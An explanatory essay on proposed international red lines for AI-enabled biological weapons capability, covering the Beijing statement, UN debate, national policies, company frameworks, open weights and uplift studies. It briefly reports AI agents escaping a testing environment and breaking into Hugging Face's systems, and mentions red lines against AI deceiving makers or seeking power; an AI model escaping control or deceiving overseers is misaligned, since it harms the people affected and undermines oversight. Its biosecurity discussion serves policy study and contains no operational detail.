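# Should there be internationally agreed red lines on AI-enabled biological capabilities?

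## What the proposed red lines say and the case for them

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that no AI system, developer or user may cross, whatever the benefit. The red lines discussed here are limits that governments would agree with each other on how much AI systems may help someone who wants to turn a virus, bacterium or toxin into a weapon. Since 2024, groups of scientists, campaigners and the head of a leading AI company have all asked governments for limits on dangerous AI, with biological weapons usually near the top of the list. Their requests differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

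The debate concerns two kinds of AI. General language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and can explain a paper, write code or help plan a project. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules or systems. The best-known related program is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed to predict the shapes of proteins. The worry about language models is mostly that they could make a dangerous project feasible for people who lack the training for it. Design tools raise concern mostly because people who already have the training could use them to make something more harmful than they could have made before. The two kinds are increasingly used together, since a language model that writes code can also run a design tool for its user.

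The proposals also differ on what to prohibit. A use ban would forbid using AI to make biological weapons, while a capability limit would forbid building or releasing AI that could give serious help in making them. A use ban applies to the person who tries to make a weapon, so a developer could comply with it while selling the most capable biology model on the market. A capability limit applies to the developer before anyone has tried to make a weapon, and it requires someone to test the model and decide whether it is too capable. It would also make AI less useful to vaccine researchers, because the skills that help them overlap with those that would help an attacker. Almost any government could sign a use ban, but much of the dispute is over whether one would change anything, and whether governments could define, agree on and enforce a capability limit.

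### The Beijing statement

The clearest early text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, 24 technical and governance experts signed the resulting text. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

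IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of catastrophic or even existential risks from AI within our lifetimes. It calls for cooperation like that of the Cold War, when scientists and governments on both sides worked together to avoid nuclear war. It proposes five red lines to help countries coordinate, and describes the list as incomplete. Four concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, carry out serious cyberattacks unaided or deceive their makers. Under the fifth, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The clause also refers to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, but the wording is ambiguous. It could mean that AI systems must not violate the treaties themselves, or that they must not help anyone else to. The second reading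 makes more sense, because treaties bind states and not software. It is also much broader than a ban on help with design, since the biological treaty covers producing and stockpiling weapons as well as designing them.

This is a capability limit, or close to one. But the signatories did not define "substantially", and nearly everything hangs on that word.

One problem with defining a red line by uplift is the choice of baseline. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as web search. If "ordinary resources" comes to include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little to the one before. Those small increases could then add up to far more uplift than the red line allows, without any single model crossing it.

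Another question is whose ability counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises an untrained person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and an expert team's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the experts' by only a quarter, but the experts gain ten percentage points and the novice less than one, so helping the experts adds about eleven times as much risk per attempt. The help to novices matters more only if novices who would try outnumber expert teams who would try by more than eleven to one. That may well be true, but testing the model can't establish it, so two regulators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the increase was substantial.

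The clause is also unclear about whether the line applies to a model or to the product built around it. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, so that ordinary users get no help even though the model could give it. Three of the other four Beijing lines concern what a system is "able" to do, but the weapons line concerns an increase in what people can do, so a well-guarded model might not cross it. That would be harder to argue for the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, because users can remove the refusals and the developer cannot recall the model.

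The signatories were more specific about enforcement. They wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries would align their domestic rules with a global standard, and their access to world markets would depend on passing an international audit of those rules. Developers would have to show by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross a line. IDAIS also called for methods to put the lines into practice before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them, which implies that good enough methods did not exist in March 2024.

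The "consensus" in the statement was among twenty-four experts and included no governments. The statement still shows that prominent scientists from China and the West could agree on one text that names biological weapons, which is some evidence that experts are not split along national lines on the subject.

### NTI's forum and the Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has taken a more cautious approach. In 2023 it proposed an international forum on AI and biology. It began planning the forum in 2024 and held a first meeting that year with more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers. The forum is now called the AIxBio Global Forum, after policy shorthand for the intersection of AI and the life sciences.

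NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the research institute RAND and Tianjin University's biosafety centre, and from institutions in India, Jordan, Nigeria and Singapore. Two working groups support them, one on biological design tools and the other on evaluating risks and watching for new ones. The Forum's stated aims, which do not include a treaty, are a shared understanding of the risks, better protective tools and practices, and the adoption of national and global governance.

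The Forum's 2025 statement, which more than 35 experts joined, takes a similar position. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* summarises their concerns. AI could lower the barriers for people who want to do harm with biology, and it could increase the harm they are able to do. These concerns correspond roughly to the separate worries about language models and design tools. The experts added that AI could weaken the systems that detect and stop biological threats. The Beijing clause does not obviously cover this danger, since a tool that helps someone evade a defence need not help anyone design a weapon.

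The experts called for technical guardrails together with national and international governance. NTI itself recommended that governments and private funders pay for research on guardrails for biological AI tools, that life science funders consider safety and security when they award money, and that governments spread good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. None of these measures is a red line, because a developer could meet every request and still release a model of any capability, provided it had reasonable safeguards. The signatories therefore did not endorse a prohibition here, though some may want one.

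NTI's work with Concordia AI may matter more to red lines in practice. The two organisations have set up a working group, with technical input from the nonprofit SecureBio, to improve the tests that measure what AI models can do in biology. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run such tests. The group has no mandate to set limits, but a capability limit needs a capability threshold, which is a stated level of tested ability at which a restriction applies. Governments cannot share a threshold if their testers measure different things. Any future red lines will probably rely on work like this, which will be useful to companies and national regulators even if governments never agree on red lines.

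NTI has grown more concerned about the pace of progress. Its spring 2026 horizon scan, a regular survey of new developments, found that protein design tools had kept improving and that coding agents had lowered the barriers to computational biology. NTI concluded that although each advance looked small, together they were outpacing the frameworks meant to govern them.

Security officials have considered the subject at side events of the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of ministers, generals and diplomats, including a tabletop exercise in February 2025. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scripted crisis and decide at each stage what they would do. This is a good way to find out where responsibility for acting is unclear, but it isn't evidence of how likely the crisis is, because the organisers write the script.

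### From the Global Call to the Security Council

In September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The first danger they listed was engineered pandemics.

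The Call covers AI as a whole, and its signatories left governments to decide where the lines should go. That helps explain how so many people could sign, but it also makes their number weak evidence of support for any particular limit on biology. The deadline was ambitious, and governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

The most prominent request since then came from inside the industry. On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council met to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on that subject. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened it and argued that AI was spreading cyber, biological and chemical expertise that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. On that reasoning, AI falls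 within the Council's remit of international peace and security. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reported that he called AI the most important global security issue and named two main risks: misuse, for example by terrorists building biological weapons, and models that outgrow their developers' control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments,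 and for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

The weapons proposal is a use ban, so it would restrict much less than the Beijing scientists proposed. On its own it would add little, since the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans developing these weapons by any method. It would also have little effect on Anthropic's work. On the day of the speech, the company announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system that might have uses in gene therapy. A use ban would allow such work, while a badly drawn capability limit might block it. The other two requests could make the proposal more effective. Once states can test each other's models against a common standard, they would only need to agree on which results are unacceptable to set a capability limit.

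None of the other speakers called for a limit on biological capabilities either. Xinhua reported that Bengio listed catastrophic misuse among three major threats and called for international agreements on AI that is safe by design. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, instead warned against fear-based narratives. Delangue said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

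Delangue pointed to an incident that July, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Defending against a disease is different from defending against a cyberattack, and slower, but anyone who drafts a capability limit for biology will have to answer the same complaint from people who make vaccines and diagnostic tests.

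Governments mostly responded by discussing AI governance in general. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report, gives the positions of all five permanent members, and by its account none of them addressed the weapons ban. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and equal weight on development and security. The British foreign secretary stressed AI safety and the transparency of AI companies. Russia's deputy representative said that states should decide on controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

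The American reply was the most discouraging for supporters of red lines. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He had said much the same to the Council a year earlier, when, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. Strictly speaking, this is an objection to institutions. The United States could sign a one-paragraph ban on making biological weapons with AI without contradicting itself, because the ban would need no new body and would not slow any company down. International audits of the kind the Beijing scientists wanted would be harder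 to reconcile with its position.

Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, found that countries outside the group of leading AI powers wanted a bigger part in making the rules and wider access to the technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced systems but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Unlike a use ban, a capability limit might keep useful technology from other countries if those with the best models decided which models the rest could have. Supporters of a capability limit will need to address this concern if they want more than a few rich states to join.

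### The case for an agreement

Supporters point out that infectious disease crosses borders, so a country that regulates its own AI developers perfectly is still exposed to an outbreak that began abroad with the help of a foreign model. Most national safety rules protect residents even if neighbouring countries have none. Rules about AI and contagious weapons do this much less well, so each government has a direct stake in what the others permit.

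The same is true of developers. Suppose ten can build a model able to give serious help with a weapon. Nine keep theirs behind strong safeguards, and the tenth publishes its model for anyone to download. An attacker needs only one model and will use the tenth. Even much stronger safeguards at the other nine would do little to reduce the danger, because the least careful developer sets the risk for everybody. The nine also lose sales if customers prefer the less restricted product. A rule that bound all ten would remove that disadvantage, which is the best reason to think voluntary promises will not be enough. Amodei told the Security Council that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to Reuters.

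If one careless developer can undo the work of nine careful ones, an agreement that leaves out one capable country may achieve little. Supporters can reply that only a few developers work at the frontier. A limit covering those few would delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, even if it didn't prevent it, and governments could use the delay to stock vaccines and improve the detection of outbreaks. The value of a partial agreement would then depend on how quickly other developers catch up.

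The United States and China compete hard in AI, and neither will readily give up an advantage, but they have a shared reason to cooperate on biological risks. A contagious weapon can spread back to whoever releases it, and a terrorist group that acquired one would threaten both countries. Biology may therefore be one of the few areas of AI where each side would welcome the other's restraint. The narrow deal they reached in 2026 on AI incidents suggests that they can agree on something small when it suits them both. This argument is strongest for threats from terrorists and lone attackers, and weaker for a government that wants such weapons for itself and expects to hide them.

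The case for acting early is that no one can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and that a limit is easier to accept before companies and laboratories depend on what it forbids. In the worst case, waiting for proof of harm would mean waiting for an epidemic. But a limit set too early may be in the wrong place, and the evidence for how much weight to give the danger is still disputed.

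Finally, supporters can build on an existing norm, because nearly all governments have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. They still disagree about whether most other uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and surveillance, are wrong.

This last point is the most persuasive for a diplomat, but it supports the two kinds of red line unequally. States have renounced the weapons but never the knowledge or tools that might help to make them, and they have always protected peaceful biology. The existing norm therefore readily supports a use ban, as does rivals' shared interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists. The arguments from borders and from the least careful developer require more, because they concern which models exist and who can get hold of them, and a use ban restricts neither. Amodei's plan, which puts the narrow agreement first and pursues testing and verification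 alongside it, looks like an attempt to move in steps from a use ban to limits on the models themselves. The risk is that governments sign the first part, which requires almost nothing of them, and treat the matter as settled.

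## Who would draw the line: governments, companies or scientists

A ban on using AI to make weapons would not settle how capable a model may be. In late 2026, that decision is mostly up to the company that built the model. Officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and London have all named biological misuse as a danger, but none of the four has set a limit on models' biological capability. They disagree about whether the law should require developers to set their own limits, and about who should check them.

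### The United States

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into the office building next to the West Wing. Hersman and Nelson (2026) write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the tubes held the ingredients of a deadly pandemic, and that Casagrande said the recipe came from an AI chatbot. Having the ingredients is far from having a weapon, but the demonstration made an impression on security officials.

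The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) followed that October. President Biden used a Korean War-era law on industrial production to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. The reporting threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so that smaller design tools would be reported too. These rules did not stop anyone from building or releasing a model. Officials were meant to learn what existed before deciding what to forbid, which was a sensible way to start, but they never forbade anything.

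President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credits the country's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In biology, the best reason for this view is that if a rule slowed only American companies, the most capable biology model might come from somewhere with weaker safeguards. An agreement that bound every leading developer would address this concern, but the administration is wary of such agreements too, because it distrusts international bodies.

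Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nonetheless kept part of what Biden started. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a plan to remove regulations and support open-source AI that also includes national security testing and biosecurity measures. The plan's biosecurity section mostly concerns checks on DNA orders. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for biological and other security risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the testing provision as important work. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the plan increased oversight while keeping "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations".

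The June 2026 order goes further in one respect, because the government itself sets a capability threshold. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to devise classified tests for determining which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated even this as a large change of position. However, the tests measure cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biological capabilities but unremarkable hacking skills would not qualify. Other governments could also hardly adopt the threshold, because the tests are classified.

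The current policy on biology is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models for risks that include biosecurity. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an internal team, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee would each check that the monitoring works. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

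In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) objects that companies still decide for themselves when a risk has become serious enough to act on. Panjabi recalls advising against alerting the president one night in 2023, when news arrived that bird flu had infected a man in Cambodia and killed his daughter. Officials had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and the hospital data they checked showed nothing unusual.

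Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action. For example, evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to overcome laboratory problems that once required an expert's judgement would lead to independent testing of models before release. This trigger is effectively a capability threshold. It may be easier to agree on than a red line, because crossing it would set off a planned response that need not be a ban.

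A threshold also needs people to monitor it. About 30 officials worked on biosecurity at the White House by the end of Biden's term, and at times under Trump nobody there has worked only on biosecurity, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing", and that it was strengthening Biden-era policies it considered limited.

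California and New York have moved ahead of the federal government by passing laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026), though a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons, but lets them choose their own limits.

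Other American specialists would put more effort into defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threat it poses. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) include rules for AI models in a much broader programme of detecting outbreaks, tracing attackers and recovering from an attack. Defences have the great advantage of also working against natural epidemics and attackers who don't use AI. However, they take years to build, and a developer can publish a model at any time.

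### China

Chinese officials speak more favorably of global rules than American ones do. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Premier Li Qiang asking for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible" and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it was looking for encouraging remarks, but none that it found sets a limit on biological capabilities. The closest is Xi Jinping's agreement with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which restricts how two governments use AI but not the models themselves.

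The Chinese government text that deals most directly with biology is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024. It lists the risk that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it advises developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training. The 2025 revision treats the spread of such knowledge as a form of loss of control and warns that extremists could exploit it. The advice about data comes closer to a capability limit than anything in current American federal policy, since it affects what a model can learn as well as what it will answer. But the framework is not binding, and "sensitive" is as vague as "substantially" in the Beijing scientists' statement.

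Officials in Beijing want AI to drive economic growth, and they want the UN to make the global rules. Their best argument is that developing countries will not accept limits written by a few rich ones. Critics reply that China's support for rules abroad has put very little burden on its own developers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They found it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test models itself. They thought the government backed the network chiefly to gain a part in global discussions, although the experts involved seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe.

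Chinese experts have gone further than their government. In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, published a risk management framework that covers several risks, including help with biological weapons. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. When the laboratory tested a range of recent models, it found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The framework contains the sort of limit that foreign campaigners ask for, but the government has not made it binding, and foreigners who cite it as China's position are mistaken.

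### The European Union and Britain

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble gives lower barriers to making biological weapons as an example. Developers can comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always examine biological misuse. They must define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, explain which tiers they would accept, and hold a model back or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act.

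Developers therefore have to draw a line, but they choose where it goes. The argument for this is that any test score written into a statute would be out of date before legislators voted on it. The weakness is that two developers could put equally capable models in different tiers and both comply. Much depends on how the Commission enforces the Act, which lets it fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its officials compared developers' tiers and rejected the loosest, they could create a common European threshold without any parliament debating it.

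The AI Act sets red lines by banning several uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but its list of bans does not include biological weapons. It also exempts models built solely for scientific research, and a specialised protein model may not count as general-purpose. Many of the design tools that worry biosecurity experts therefore probably fall outside its strictest rules.

Britain has expertise in testing but no comparable statute. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous biological and chemical abilities, often before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a model's release. Supporters think developers show more to a tester that is not also a regulator, but a company with something to hide can stop cooperating.

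The British government has also tried to get others to agree on thresholds. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, which it hosted with South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU pledged to work on shared thresholds, with biological and chemical weapons as a leading example. This is the closest governments have come to addressing red lines on biology. But China did not sign, and although the governments had hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, that summit produced no shared thresholds.

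The latest attempt, a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, is broader. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better place than most to discuss a limit. So far the compact has no biological threshold. The independent checks would be its most useful part for biology, because they could give governments the measurements needed to set one.

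### The companies

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Those that prefer to set these limits themselves can argue on practical grounds that the people who train a model are the first to learn what it can do. If a test turns out to be useless, they can also change a threshold within days, while a treaty conference would need years.

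Companies can also change their limits for worse reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its earlier promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. Both decisions make sense for a company that expects its competitors to carry on regardless. But they also mean that neither policy is a red line, since a company can loosen its limits when a competitor acts unsafely, which is when those limits are most needed.

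Hersman and Nelson argue that companies do not know enough to draw the line well, because they lack classified intelligence about which states and groups want these weapons and what is holding them back. They suspect that this is partly why some laboratories have retreated from their commitments. They also argue that developers concentrate on the lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglect state programmes, organised groups and agents that do not spread from person to person.

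Governments also do not see inside the models or what users ask them. When Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse and banned the accounts, as Panjabi recounts, it acted on evidence that officials would have had trouble getting themselves. Hersman and Nelson propose joint teams of security-cleared staff from governments and companies. This would improve the tests, but someone would still have to decide what to do with a model that failed one.

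Some companies would prefer governments to decide, so that careless rivals cannot undercut them. Amodei signed the accord less than a week after asking the Security Council for a ban on AI-made bioweapons, and the two are consistent if he regards voluntary promises as a stopgap. Opponents say these companies want rules that hurt smaller competitors, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits that would bankrupt a start-up. This is a fair objection to licensing schemes that cover the whole industry, but a weaker one to a limit on the few models with serious biological capabilities, which start-ups seldom have the money to build.

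### The protein designers

In March 2024, after a meeting at the University of Washington, a group of scientists who build protein design tools published their own commitments, called Responsible AI x Biodesign. More than 170 scientists eventually signed, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, to help evaluate the risks of their tools, and to report worrying conduct. They also said that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweigh the potential for harm.

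Many in the field resist anything stricter. Most of their tools come from universities, where researchers publish code so that others can check and improve it, and a small laboratory could not pay for the evaluations that OpenAI or Google can. They also point out that a design harms nobody until someone makes it, which is why their commitments rely so heavily on DNA suppliers. This last argument is strong, but the commitments bind only the people who signed and carry no penalty for breaking them, and a tool's developer cannot control where its users buy their DNA.

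Some scientists have gone beyond these promises and limited what a model can do. In 2025, the developers of Evo 2, a large genome model led by the Arc Institute in California, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. No law required this, so scientists' own norms can evidently produce a capability limit, though they cannot make other laboratories follow it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones. Small laboratories would then not have to pay for evaluation, and someone other than a tool's developers would assess its risk.

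### The dispute over open weights

Evo 2 is also an open-weight model. Supporters of open release care first about access. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an American company, and a university in a poor country can adapt one to local diseases. Supporters also value scrutiny, because outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a company selling access would not allow.

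In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open AI models should measure marginal risk, meaning what an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other technology. They found that the research on biological weapons had mostly not done this. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency came to a similar view and advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them for the time being. The Trump administration has gone further and encourages them.

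Biosecurity specialists argue that a company whose chatbot is helping an attacker can close the account and fix the model the same day, while the developer of an open model can do neither. Users can also train away an open model's refusals for a small fraction of what the model cost to build, so testers have to assess what it could do without safeguards.

OpenAI tried to make this comparison before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology, as a determined attacker might. The resulting model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. The release was justified by the marginal standard. Advocates of openness are right to insist on a comparison, but it needs a fixed starting point, because the shifting baseline that complicates the Beijing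 scientists' red line is a problem here too.

Developers may be able to publish a model's weights without including dangerous biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a language model's training data and then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The model withstood far more of this retraining than models with conventional safeguards did, and its general abilities barely declined. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

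If filtering holds up on larger models, governments could allow open release of filtered language models and restrict only the rest, which would remove much of the conflict with people who want access. A chatbot would still be useful to nearly everyone without most of its information about viruses. Filtering is harder to apply to biological design tools, because it would remove the capability to model viruses that vaccine researchers want from them.

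## How strong the evidence is and where a line could be drawn

Setting a limit requires some view of how dangerous the models are, and expert opinion on that has changed a lot since 2023. In July of that year, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might fill in the steps of making a biological weapon that people can't learn from Google or textbooks. The published evidence behind such warnings was thin. In the best-known exercise, at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got some relevant answers. No comparison group used a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added.

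Two trials published in early 2024 made that comparison. RAND had small teams plan an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Those who had GPT-4 gave slightly better answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that experts at both organisations thought at the time that language models did not raise the risk of a bioweapon, partly because there was too little data to train them on.

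By 2025 the developers were less sure that their models were safe. In May Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* describes it as the first major laboratory to do so because of concerns about bioweapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, attribute the decision partly to the company's own trials, in which its models gave novices notable help with acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

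The doubt now extends to whether models could help experts, not just novices. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones.

If a company can't rule out that its model poses a serious biological risk, it is sensible to add safeguards, because a false alarm would mostly just inconvenience some biologists. The same uncertainty is a much weaker reason for governments to forbid the model altogether. Tests are unlikely ever to rule out the risk for a very capable model, so a red line based on this standard could cover every frontier model.

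### Test scores and laboratory trials

The most cited evidence of danger is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions of the kind a virologist might put to a colleague when an experiment has gone wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 172 of the test's 279 questions need images and that human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities in early 2025.

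The experts' low score partly reflects strict marking. According to Zhang and colleagues, each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate must pick out every true one. Suppose that a question has five statements and that mistakes are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right 24% of the time (0.75⁵). At 85% per statement, the score rises to 44%, which is about what o3 achieved on the full test. So o3 did better than the experts, but on these assumptions its lead in judging individual statements was smaller than its lead in the scores. It still got more than half of the questions wrong.

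Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had also taken. But they got only about 17% of answers right, and the models often did better alone than when a novice used them. The study's main limits are that participants knew whether they were supposed to have AI, only ten of them took the written and multiple-choice tests, and nobody had to do any laboratory work.

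In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the main stages of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

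This trial is the strongest evidence against an emergency in 2025, but people on both sides have read too much into it. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

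A model can score well on tests even if novices who use it get weak results in the lab. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice often doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Some of the difficulty is physical. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Many participants also made poor use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image.

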